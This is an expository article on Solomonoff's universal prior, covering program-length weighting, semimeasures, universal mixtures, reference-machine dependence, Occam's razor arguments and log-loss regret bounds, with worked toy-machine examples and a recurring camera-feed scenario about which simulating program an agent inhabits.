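# The universal prior for an agent that does not know which computation it is in

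## Background: programs as hypotheses about where observations come from

The universal prior, a rule from the theory of induction, assigns a probability to every computer program before any evidence comes in, treating each program as a hypothesis about the source of a stream of observations. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, and the agent then rules out programs that contradict its observations. Some of the programs that generate an agent's observations do so by simulating a world and picking out a point in it, so the prior also interests people who study what an ideal reasoner should believe about its own place in the world.

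An agent's only input might be a video camera. The robot in Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, for example, has a webcam with 1920 by 1080 pixels, 32 bits of colour per pixel and 60 frames per second. Each frame is then about 66 million bits, each second is about 4 billion, and the whole feed is one long string of zeros and ones. Many programs print exactly this string, including the following three. The physics program simulates a physical world from its laws and starting state, finds the camera in it, and prints what the sensor registers. The nested program simulates another world whose inhabitants use computers to simulate the camera, and prints the computers' output. The transcript program stores the pixels as a list and prints the list without simulating anything.

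The three programs' outputs are identical so far, so the recorded frames are not enough to distinguish the programs, though their outputs may diverge at the next frame. The programs also differ in length. The transcript program needs roughly 239 billion bits for one minute of the feed, unless the list can be compressed. The laws in the physics program may take only a few kilobytes, on Arbital's rough guess, but that program also needs an address that specifies where in the simulated world to read off the observations, and an address can be long. Arbital illustrates this with pi. A short program can print the digits of pi, and if those digits are as patternless as they look, the text of *Hamlet* occurs somewhere among them, but the number giving its starting position is about as long as *Hamlet* itself. The nested program has to specify a location in another world's computers. *The Solomonoff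 Prior is Malign*, an essay developing an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano, is about the possibility that programs of this kind are short enough to matter.

The agent wants to know how much weight to give each of these programs. It also has to decide what to do in the meantime, because new frames keep arriving.

No law predicts every speck of noise in a video frame, so a program that prints definite pixels has to store the specks bit by bit. Arbital therefore prefers hypotheses that output a probability for the next bit instead of the bit itself. A very short program can then model a fair coin, giving the sequence heads, tails, tails, tails, heads a probability of 1/32. Both versions are common in the literature.

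### Machines and the length of programs

Programs and observations are both bit strings, which are finite sequences of zeros and ones. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of instructions and never runs out of memory. Because each list is finite, the machines can be numbered. A universal machine takes a number *i* and an input, reconstructs the *i*-th machine, and runs it on that input, so it can run any program. There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and the length of a program is defined only once one of them is chosen as the reference machine.

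A suitable universal machine *U* can imitate any other machine *T* after reading a fixed string $r_T$. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) writes this as $T(p) = U(r_T\,p)$ for every program *p*. Moving from *T* to *U* therefore lengthens every program by the same amount, the length of $r_T$. This limits how much the choice of machine matters, although $r_T$ may be long.

If each string of length *n* gets the probability weight $2^{-n}$, the weights sum to infinity, because there are $2^n$ strings of each length *n* and together they already have a total weight of 1. Solomonoff patched this problem in a 1960 report by multiplying the weight of a string of length *k* by $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, for a small ε. The cleaner remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, a set in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set,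 but 0 and 01 could not both belong to one.

We can see why this works by tossing a fair coin repeatedly and recording each result as 0 or 1. The chance that the record starts with a given program *p* is $2^{-|p|}$, where |*p*| is the length of *p*. The record cannot start with two different programs from the set, because one would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their chances add up to at most 1. For the four strings just listed, the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

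A camera feed has no natural end, so for endless output the theory uses a variant called the monotone machine. It reads input bits one at a time as needed and prints output as it goes, never taking back what it has printed. For a given stretch of output, only the inputs just long enough to produce it count, and again none of these is the beginning of another. On this machine, the transcript program is a short instruction to copy, followed by the pixels. Some inputs make the machine stop printing permanently, so the probabilities of the universal prior may sum to less than one.

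### Bayes' rule and the starting weights

Bayes' rule determines what becomes of the weights when an observation *x* arrives. One multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to *x*, and then divides by the sum of all these products so that the weights again total one:

$$w_{\text{new}}(i) = \frac{w(i)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p_j(x)}$$

Suppose three hypotheses have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and they assign probabilities 1, 1/2 and 0 to the next bit being a 1. If the agent then sees a 1, it multiplies each weight by the matching probability, which gives 1/2, 1/8 and 0. These products sum to 5/8, and dividing each by that sum gives the new weights 4/5, 1/5 and 0. The sum 5/8 is also the probability that the agent, averaging over its hypotheses, assigned to a 1 before it looked.

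A program that prints definite bits gives every observation a probability of one or zero, so Bayes' rule either keeps the program or eliminates it. The physics, nested and transcript programs have all printed the record correctly, so the ratios between their weights are the same as before the camera was turned on. Those ratios depend entirely on the starting weights, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

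Many Bayesians accept what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the establishment view, that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by the rule above, while the prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. Solomonoff wanted a single prior fit for every problem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the resulting universal prior as a way to reconcile Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations with William of Ockham's advice, as they read him, to keep only the simplest. The prior keeps every consistent program and gives shorter ones more weight. Because of limits on what a computer can calculate, Sterkenburg doubts that any prior can be universal in the sense its defenders want.

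### Computable quantities and limits

A quantity is computable if some program, given any margin of error, returns a value within that margin and stops. The probability that the universal prior gives to a string *x* is not computable, but it can be approximated. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sketches a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total each time a program *p* finishes printing *x*. The total never falls, and it converges to the probability from below, which makes the probability *lower semicomputable*. The procedure doesn't show how close the total is to the probability, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print *x* on the next one, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will.

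Predictions are harder to approximate than the probabilities they are calculated from. The probability that the next bit is a 1, given *x*, is the probability of *x* followed by a 1 divided by the probability of *x*. The estimates of both probabilities rise as the calculation proceeds, so their ratio can move up or down. Leike and Hutter proved that this conditional probability is not even lower semicomputable. It is only limit-computable, which means that some program produces a series of guesses that converges on the correct value but, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses, need not get closer at each step. One can stop the program at any time and take the current guess, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has.

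A cleverer definition could not avoid this, because a predictor that learns every computable sequence must itself be incomputable. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable method *P* for predicting bits, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running *P* on the bits so far and appending a bit to which *P* gave a probability of at most one half. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, yet *P* never gives its next bit a probability above one half.

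Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless if an ordinary machine cannot approximate it, so they require any ideal model to be at least limit-computable. To approximate anything beyond that level, a machine would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. Sterkenburg replies that limit-computability helps little, because anyone who has to make an actual prediction must at some point settle for the current guess. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it; if no computable rule does, the predictor was never attainable. His objection seems right for practical prediction, but it does not affect the use of the prior to define what an agent without computational limits would believe, which is how most of the literature on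 an agent's location uses it.

### Agents, environments and losses

So far the agent has only observed. The standard formal model of an agent that also acts divides time into steps. At step *t*, the agent chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward (a number the agent tries to accumulate). A policy is a function that takes the history of actions and percepts so far and returns the next action. The environment supplies the percepts, and no percept may depend on actions the agent has not yet taken.

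An agent that exchanges only actions and observations with its environment is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who deals with his world from outside, like the player of a video game, with Emmy, who is part of her world and must also deal with problems inside her own head. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's prediction method to action, models agents like Alexei.

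The physics program fits poorly with the Cartesian model, in which the agent's actions arrive from outside as inputs. The program simulates the whole world around the camera, including the hardware on which the agent runs, so it determines by itself what the agent will do. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on this problem, argues that the leading models of induction give a reasoner no way to treat its own computations as processes in the world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead starts with the environment, which it models as a universal computation that simulates the agent along with everything else, and then adopts that environment as the reference machine.

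A loss function measures how well an agent is doing by assigning a number to each outcome, with lower numbers being better. The usual choice for prediction is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is 1 if the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2, 3 if it gave it 1/8, and infinite if it gave it 0. Losses add up over time. An agent that acts can use the negative of its reward as its loss and choose the action with the lowest weighted average loss over the programs.

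The three camera programs pose no special problem for prediction, since each prints pixels and log loss depends only on the pixels. But suppose the camera watches a corridor and the agent controls a fire door. If the physics program is correct, closing the door may trap somebody out of view. The transcript program contains no corridor and nobody to trap. A loss function defined on pixels applies to both programs, but one meant to measure harm to people needs a way to determine whether a program contains any people.

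### History

The idea that a program can stand for a hypothesis came up at the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956. John McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff offered a counterexample, the problem of continuing a sequence from its initial segment. McCarthy asked in reply whether, if we saw a machine produce the segment and keep going, we wouldn't accept the continuation as a reasonable extrapolation. Gács and Vitányi, who recount the exchange, say it went no further. Solomonoff circulated a first outline of the universal prior in 1960 and published the full account in two papers in 1964. In the abstract of the first, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he acknowledged that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in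 Moscow, supplied the rigour in work of 1970 and 1971, and most authors now use his version. Solomonoff welcomed it, but it bothered him that the probabilities could sum to less than one, and he kept rescaling them for the rest of his career. In the late 1990s Wei Dai, on his own mailing list, used the prior to measure how likely an observer is to find itself having one experience rather than another. Hal Finney and Paul Christiano later wrote up versions of this proposal, which Dai has since rejected.

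## How the prior assigns weight to programs

To find the probability that the universal prior gives to a string of observations *x*, we feed the reference machine the results of fair coin tosses and ask how likely its output is to begin with *x*. In symbols,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here *U* is the reference machine, and $U(p)=x*$ means that *U*, after reading *p*, prints a string that begins with *x*. The sum covers only the inputs just long enough to produce *x*, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls minimal programs. Without this restriction the sum would be infinite, because adding one junk bit to a program of length *n* gives two programs of length *n* + 1 that also print *x* and together contribute as much as the original. The four programs with two junk bits would contribute the same amount again, and so on.

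### A machine with five instructions

The toy machine below has five instructions and prints nothing until it has read one of them in full. It is too limited to be universal, but the sum works the same way.

| Input begins with | Output | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010101… without end | 1/2 |
| 10 | 000000… without end | 1/4 |
| 110 | 011, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 1110 | 111111… without end | 1/16 |
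| 1111 | a copy of the rest of the input | 1/16 |

Let *x* be 01. The instructions 0 and 110 both lead to output that begins with 01, so they contribute 1/2 and 1/8. The instructions 10 and 1110 contribute nothing. The copying instruction 1111, which plays the part of the transcript program, prints 01 only if the next two tosses are 0 and 1. The minimal program is therefore 111101, which has six bits and contributes 1/64. The total is

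$$M(01) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{64} = \tfrac{41}{64}$$

The weights of the minimal programs for *x* sum to at most one, because none of these programs is the beginning of another. The weights of all strings of a given length also sum to at most one, because each run of tosses produces one output, and that output has only one beginning of that length. On the toy machine, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have weights 17/64, 41/64, 1/64 and 5/64, which sum to one.

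The probability that the next bit after 01 is a 0 is *M*(010) divided by *M*(01). The instruction 0 contributes 1/2 to *M*(010) and the seven-bit copying program contributes 1/128, for a total of 65/128. Dividing this by *M*(01), which is 82/128, gives 65/82, or about 79 per cent.

### Where the missing probability goes

After three bits, the toy machine's probabilities no longer add up. The string 011 has probability 1/8 + 1/128 = 17/128. Only the copying instruction can extend it, and that instruction gives 1/256 each to 0110 and 0111. These sum to 1/128, which is 1/8 less than the probability of 011. The missing 1/8 is the probability of the instruction 110, which prints 011 and then nothing more. An agent that has seen 011 would give each possible next bit a probability of 1/34, leaving 16/17 assigned to neither.

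An ordinary probability measure μ satisfies μ(*x*) = μ(*x*0) + μ(*x*1), because another bit always follows *x*. A semimeasure need only satisfy μ(*x*) ≥ μ(*x*0) + μ(*x*1), and the difference is the weight of the programs that print *x* and nothing more.

On a universal machine, some probability goes missing at every length. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove this with a short construction. Take any program whose output begins with a string *x* of *n* bits, and put in front of it a routine that runs the program until it has printed *n* bits and then stops. The routine needs a fixed number of bits, plus *K*(*n*) bits to specify *n*. The quantity *K*(*n*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *n*, the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs it. Every program for *x* thus has a partner that stops right after *x* and is longer by a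 fixed number of bits plus *K*(*n*). It follows that

$$\frac{M(x)-M(x0)-M(x1)}{M(x)} \ge c\,2^{-K(n)}$$

for some constant *c* > 0 that doesn't depend on *x*. The guaranteed loss is larger at lengths with a short description, such as 2²⁰, than at an irregular number of about the same size.

Some authors interpret the missing share as something like the chance that the universe ends, which would matter to an agent that has to value that outcome. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a formal necessity, and asks why we wouldn't encode the end of the universe in the bits themselves if we want to allow for it. The share is necessary because the prior needs a complete list of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable probability measures and nothing else, for much the same reason that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. A program can list all monotone machines, but that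 list includes machines that stop producing output. Solomonoff's rescaling removes the missing share, but the resulting probabilities are only limit-computable.

### The prior as a mixture of hypotheses

The toy machine's probabilities also come out of a different calculation. Treat each instruction as a hypothesis whose weight is the chance of tossing it. Four of the hypotheses predict definite output, and the copying instruction amounts to the hypothesis that the observations are themselves fair coin tosses, which gives 01 a probability of 1/4. The weighted average for 01 is

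$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{41}{64}$$

as before. Levin's second definition of the universal prior generalises this calculation. List all the lower semicomputable semimeasures as $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$, and give each of them a positive weight $w_i$. The weights must sum to at most one and be lower semicomputable too. The universal mixture is then

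$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

The universal prior can be defined using a universal machine or as a universal mixture. Textbooks had long treated the two definitions as interchangeable because each gives every string at least a constant fraction of the weight the other gives it. Wood and colleagues proved that, leaving aside the empty string, the two definitions produce exactly the same set of priors.

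The proof from machine to mixture follows the toy example. If the universal machine's code for $T_i$, the *i*-th machine, has $c_i$ bits, we can group the programs in the sum by their codes:

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-c_i}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed with coin tosses, prints a string beginning with *x*. Levin had shown that the functions $\lambda_i$ are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, again leaving aside the empty string. The codes are self-delimiting, so their weights sum to at most one, and *M* is a universal mixture.

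Conversely, given a set of weights, we can build a machine that assigns them. Suppose a hypothesis has weight 5/8. Since 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8, we can give it two codes, one of one bit and one of three bits. When we know a weight only through estimates that rise towards it, we add another code each time the estimate rises. Because the weights sum to at most one, there are always enough unused codes of the required lengths.

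Some papers define the prior using programs that print definite bits, and others use hypotheses that output probabilities. Both definitions give the same set of priors. Sterkenburg calls this result a representation theorem and gives a more general version, in which the fair coin can be replaced by any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. As the universal machine varies, such a source generates the same family of priors as the fair coin.

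However, the probabilities of strings do not determine how the weight is divided among hypotheses. Giving weight 1/2 to "always 0" and weight 1/2 to "always 1" assigns every string the same probability as giving the full weight to the single hypothesis "toss a coin once and repeat the result for ever". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adopts the common choice $w_i = 2^{-K(i)}$, where *K*(*i*) is the complexity of the hypothesis's number in the list. Hutter has argued that these weights are optimal because they are at least a constant fraction of any other permitted weights. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, proved that every universal prior can be written with weights that have this property, and also with computable weights, which lack it. The property therefore doesn't pick out a better prior. An agent that asks which program produces its observations needs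 the codes of a particular reference machine as well as the function *M*.

### Dominance

No term of a mixture is negative, so dropping all but one can only lower the sum:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

That line is the whole proof that a universal mixture dominates each of its hypotheses. The fraction $w_i$ depends on the hypothesis but not on *x*, so it is the same whether *x* is a minute of video or a billion years of it. On the toy machine, the fair-coin hypothesis has weight 1/16, so every string gets at least 1/16 of the probability a fair coin would give it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the property in terms of machines: if a machine *T* has a code of length *k*, then *M*(*x*) is at least $2^{-k}$ times the probability that *T* prints *x* when fed random bits. Taking logarithms of this inequality gives an upper bound on the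 predictor's regret.

A semimeasure can be dominant without being a mixture of this kind. Wood and colleagues construct a counterexample from any dominant semimeasure δ. They set the probabilities of the one-bit strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each and halve the probability of every longer string. The result still dominates everything that δ did, with constants half as large. But the probabilities of 0 and 1 now sum to 1, while under the universal prior of a universal machine they always sum to less than 1. So the new semimeasure is dominant but is not the universal prior of any universal machine. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), such semimeasures have the same optimality properties as the universal prior. They come from machines that do not simply read a code and then run the coded machine on the rest of the input.

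### Changing the reference machine

Let *A* and *B* be universal machines. Suppose *A* can imitate *B* after reading a code of *r* bits, and *B* can imitate *A* after reading one of *s* bits. Then for every string *x*,

$$2^{-r}\,M_B(x) \;\le\; M_A(x) \;\le\; 2^{s}\,M_B(x)$$

This is the invariance theorem, stated for probabilities instead of program lengths. Solomonoff hinted at the theorem in 1964, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each stated it independently within the next five years.

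The constants can still matter a great deal to an agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that on machine *A* the physics program for the camera feed has 4,000 bits and the nested program has 4,005. The physics program then has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the nested one. Machine *B* is identical to *A* except that it swaps two codes, the 30-bit code that begins the nested program and a 20-bit code that neither program uses. The nested program has only 3,995 bits on *B*, so its weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times what it was on *A*, and 32 times that of the physics program.

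The invariance theorem holds here, since no string's probability differs by more than a factor of 1,024 between the two machines. But as long as the two programs print the same frames, Bayes' rule does not change the ratio of their weights. So an agent using *A* will keep favouring the physics program by 32 to 1, and an agent using *B* will keep favouring the nested program by the same odds.

If we may choose the machine after seeing the string, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal machines give it has no limit. Take a patternless string *z* of a million bits. Let machine *C* print *z* if its first input bit is 0 and run *A* on the remaining input if it is 1. *C* is universal and gives every string at least half the probability that *A* gives it. But *C* gives *z* a probability of at least 1/2, while *A* gives it something near $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Sterkenburg's thesis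 explains that the meaning of "up to a constant" therefore depends on what we fix first. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the constant becomes negligible per bit, but if we fix the string first, we can get any ratio we like by choosing a suitable pair of machines. The thesis also shows that even for two fixed machines, the predictions need not converge on every infinite sequence.

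Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines like *C*, which can't be built without knowing *z* in advance, as a philosophical nuisance. They propose using only natural machines, which contain no such bias. They count a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everybody accepts. They admit that nobody has agreed on that reference machine, and that choosing the most natural candidate would be circular. They also propose putting everything the agent already knows, ideally all of science, before the new data, so that the string is never short.

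Both proposals handle *C* much better than they handle *A* and *B*. Swapping two codes is much simpler than what an ordinary compiler does, so if *A* is natural, *B* presumably is too. Adding background knowledge also doesn't help if the physics program and the nested program both reproduce it.

Another option is to agree on a machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", a choice on which people converge because it stands out. People could still write programs in their preferred language by adding an interpreter. This would keep the constants small and make different people's calculations comparable, but it wouldn't show that the agreed weights are right. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to remove the choice by letting universal machines emulate one another at random and looking for the long-run distribution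 over machines. Sterkenburg's thesis reports that no such distribution exists. Solomonoff searched for an objective machine for years before accepting the choice of machine as a way to express what one already knows.

A stricter approach keeps only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory of this type. Under this approach, another 1 is still very probable after a long enough run of 1s, but the odds of 32 to 1 in the camera example no longer hold in either direction. Dropping those odds seems right, since swapping two codes reverses them, but it leaves the agent without an answer to a question that the prior appeared to settle. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* combines this dependence on the machine with the prior's incomputability in a single objection.

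### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, and the standing difficulty is to say why anyone should follow it without assuming that the world is simple. Rathmanner and Hutter offer a derivation that starts from indifference. Assume that a deterministic program of at most ℓ bits governs the world, and give all $2^\ell$ strings of ℓ bits the same probability. A program *p* shorter than ℓ bits still works if we pad it with arbitrary bits, and there are $2^{\ell-|p|}$ ways to do so. Its total probability is therefore

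$$2^{\ell-|p|} \times 2^{-\ell} = 2^{-|p|}$$

With ℓ = 10, for instance, a three-bit program accounts for 128 of the 1,024 strings and an eight-bit program for only 4. Short programs therefore get more weight, even though every string started with the same amount. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". Other advocates go further. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Solomonoff with a "perfect" theory of induction and argues that compressing descriptions almost always gives optimal prediction.

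The arithmetic in the padding argument is correct, but the argument applies indifference to the inputs of a machine rather than to ways the world might be. Applying indifference to the inputs of machine *A* and to those of machine *B* still gives different answers about which of two programs is more probable. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves point out elsewhere that indifference gives different answers when the same possibilities are described in different terms.

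They also say that the shortest program for *x* contributes so much of the sum that *M*(*x*) is approximately $2^{-K(x)}$. This is a useful rule of thumb, but Sterkenburg notes that for monotone machines, the probability and the length of the shortest program do not match even up to a constant.

In Sterkenburg's 2018 reconstruction, the advocates' argument has two premises: predictors based on the universal prior favour simplicity, and these predictors are reliable in essentially every case. He restates both premises using the representation theorem, which shows that the predictors are mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. His main objection is that the theorem about their reliability assumes that the data come from a source in that same class. He concludes that "we got out what we put in". His 2026 chapter adds that dominance is the property that provably makes the predictors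 reliable, and that it doesn't depend on how we represent the prior.

A loaded coin illustrates his point about representation. Suppose we feed the toy machine from a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. The one-bit instruction 0 now has a probability of 0.1, while the four-bit instruction 1111 has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the longer instruction has more weight. Yet by the general version of the representation theorem, universal machines produce exactly the same family of priors with this coin as with a fair one. We can describe each of these priors as favouring short programs, but also in many other ways that don't involve length.

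Calling a predictor biased towards simplicity is uninformative unless one says which descriptions count. Any assignment of probabilities corresponds to a scheme of description in which more probable strings get shorter descriptions, so every predictor favours what is simple by some scheme. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff's method and how such networks learn, and describes the "last philosophical word" on the razor as still to be written. The underlying experiments sampled a network's parameters at random and measured how often each function of binary inputs came up. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could describe briefly came up more often. Sterkenburg applies the point about descriptions to this result, arguing that it identifies one particular bias and that the open question is which kinds of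 data that bias suits.

A weak form of Occam's razor follows from the fact that the weights sum to at most 1. At most a thousand programs can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit holds for any other positive threshold, so sufficiently long programs must all have small weights. But this allows a prior to favour longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of a trillion bits, and to favour shorter ones only beyond that. Such a prior can still dominate every hypothesis in the list, so an agent using it eventually learns any computable source.

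The advocates have a better case on how soon the predictor learns than Sterkenburg's slogan about dominance suggests. A predictor that gave the true hypothesis a weight of $2^{-10}$ has a much smaller initial disadvantage to overcome than one that gave it $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and dominance alone doesn't distinguish between them. Weights based on length do well early on if the true source has a short program on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter think it absurd to doubt that the world has structure we can exploit, and few people would disagree, but this is still an assumption about the world, and the razor's defenders had hoped not to need one.

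Even this limited defence does not apply to the camera example. The priors of *A* and *B* are both dominant, and the physics program and the nested program predict the same frames, so neither eventual reliability nor speed of learning favours either program. An agent that gives the physics program odds of 32 to 1 over the nested program is relying entirely on the lengths of their codes.

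## How observations change the weights and bound prediction loss

The physics program and the nested program print the same frames, so the observations don't change the odds between them. Most programs' predictions differ, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that assigned higher probability to what the camera recorded. As a result, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most a constant that depends only on that hypothesis's starting weight.

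### Updating one bit at a time

The toy machine's five hypotheses start with weights of 1/2 for alternating 0 and 1, 1/4 for "always 0", 1/8 for printing 011 and stopping, 1/16 for "always 1" and 1/16 for the fair coin. Suppose the first bit is a 0. This has probability 1 under the first three hypotheses, 0 under "always 1" and 1/2 under the coin. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 0 and 1/32. Dividing these by their sum, 29/32, gives new weights of 16/29, 8/29, 4/29, 0 and 1/29. If the second bit is a 1, the same procedure gives 32/41, 0, 8/41, 0 and 1/41.

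To predict the third bit, the agent averages the surviving hypotheses' predictions using the current weights. The alternating hypothesis gives a 0 probability 1 and the coin hypothesis gives it 1/2, so the overall probability of a 0 is 32/41 + 1/82 = 65/82. Dividing *M*(010) by *M*(01) gave the same number earlier.

The two methods always agree. Each update multiplies the weight of hypothesis *i* by the probability that $\nu_i$ gave to the new bit, and divides it by the probability that the mixture ξ gave to that bit. Over a whole string *x*, the first set of factors multiplies out to $\nu_i(x)$ and the second to $\xi(x)$, so the current weight is

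$$w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

Averaging the predictions for a next bit *b* with these weights gives

$$\sum_i w_i(x)\,\nu_i(b\mid x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(xb)}{\xi(x)} = \frac{\xi(xb)}{\xi(x)}$$

which is the mixture's conditional probability of *b* given *x*. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, proves this for mixtures in general. An agent can therefore keep a running list of weights and discard the old frames, or keep the frames and recompute everything from the starting weights. Its predictions will be the same.

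### Log loss and regret

The agent's cumulative loss on a string *x* is the sum of its log losses (in base 2) on the separate bits. The probabilities of the separate bits multiply to $\xi(x)$, so the cumulative loss is simply $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. The agent's regret relative to hypothesis *i* is its own cumulative loss minus the loss of somebody who used $\nu_i$ alone from the start:

$$R_i(x) = -\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu_i(x) = \log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

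Dominance says that $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. Substituting the smaller quantity for $\xi(x)$ can only raise the fraction, so

$$R_i(x) \;\le\; \log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{w_i\,\nu_i(x)} = -\log_2 w_i$$

This completes the proof. The bound does not depend on the length of *x*, so the regret has the same upper bound after a billion years of video as after a minute.

On the toy machine, the fair coin has a weight of 1/16, so the agent's regret relative to it can never exceed 4 bits. The string 0110 reaches this limit:

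| Bit | Probability the agent gave it | Agent's loss | Coin's loss | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29/32 | 0.14 | 1 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 41/58 | 0.50 | 1 | −1.36 |
| 1 | 17/82 | 2.27 | 1 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 1/34 | 5.09 | 1 | 4.00 |

The agent predicts the first two bits better than the coin does, because most of its weight is on hypotheses that predict them correctly. It loses nearly all of this advantage on the third bit, where the alternating hypothesis, with 32/41 of the weight, wrongly predicts a 0. The fourth bit eliminates the program that prints 011 and stops, leaving only the coin. From then on the agent predicts exactly as the coin does, so its regret stays at 4 bits.

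The proof holds for any sequence of bits, even one that is random, that no program can generate, or that an opponent who knows the agent's method has chosen. As Sterkenburg points out, the result requires only that the competitor be in the agent's class of hypotheses, not that any hypothesis be true. If every hypothesis predicts badly, the agent will too, but its loss will exceed that of the best hypothesis by at most a constant.

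The agent can have a small regret without its predictions approaching the competitor's. Sterkenburg reports that the mixture does not always converge to the correct predictions on a sequence, even when some hypothesis in the class does. The agent may keep doing slightly better than a competitor on some bits and slightly worse on others, and the differences can cancel in the total. They can't cancel if the competitor has no loss.

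### A true program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰

Suppose a deterministic program with starting weight $2^{-10}$ prints the whole sequence correctly. Its log loss is zero, so the agent's regret relative to it equals the agent's total log loss. That loss is therefore at most 10 bits, even over an infinite sequence.

The agent loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. Its total loss is at most 10 bits, so this can happen at most ten times, and an agent that always guesses the more probable bit makes at most ten errors. Similarly, the agent can give the actual bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, and 0.99 or less at most 689 times. It can also lose all 10 bits on a single prediction, by giving the actual bit a probability of 1/1,024, if it loses nothing on the others.

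Rathmanner and Hutter give a version in natural logarithms. The agent's shortfall at each step is the probability it did not assign to the actual bit. These shortfalls sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 6.93 for a weight of $2^{-10}$. With that weight, an agent that guessed each bit by sampling from its own probabilities would therefore make fewer than seven errors on average.

No method of guessing can guarantee fewer than ten errors in every case of this kind. Hutter argues this using a class of 1,024 equally weighted sequences, one for each possible opening of ten bits. Any deterministic guesser will get all ten bits wrong on one of these openings.

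The bound on errors grows with the length of the program, but it may still be small compared with the length of the data. With the invented figure used earlier, the physics program has 4,000 bits. If it prints the camera feed exactly, the agent will guess at most 4,000 bits wrongly over the whole feed, which delivers about 4 billion bits a second. This holds even if the agent doesn't know that the physics program is the right one. The nested program prints the same frames, so their weights add up, which lowers the bound by a small fraction of a bit. The bound doesn't settle whether the weights eventually single out one program.

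### When the source is random

If the source is a biased coin, nobody can avoid errors, and one asks instead whether the agent's probabilities approach the true ones. Let μ be the true source and $w_\mu$ its starting weight. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\sum_{b}\bigl(\mu(b\mid x_{<t})-\xi(b\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the string of bits before step *t*, the inner sum covers both values of the next bit, and **E** is the average over the sequences μ might produce.

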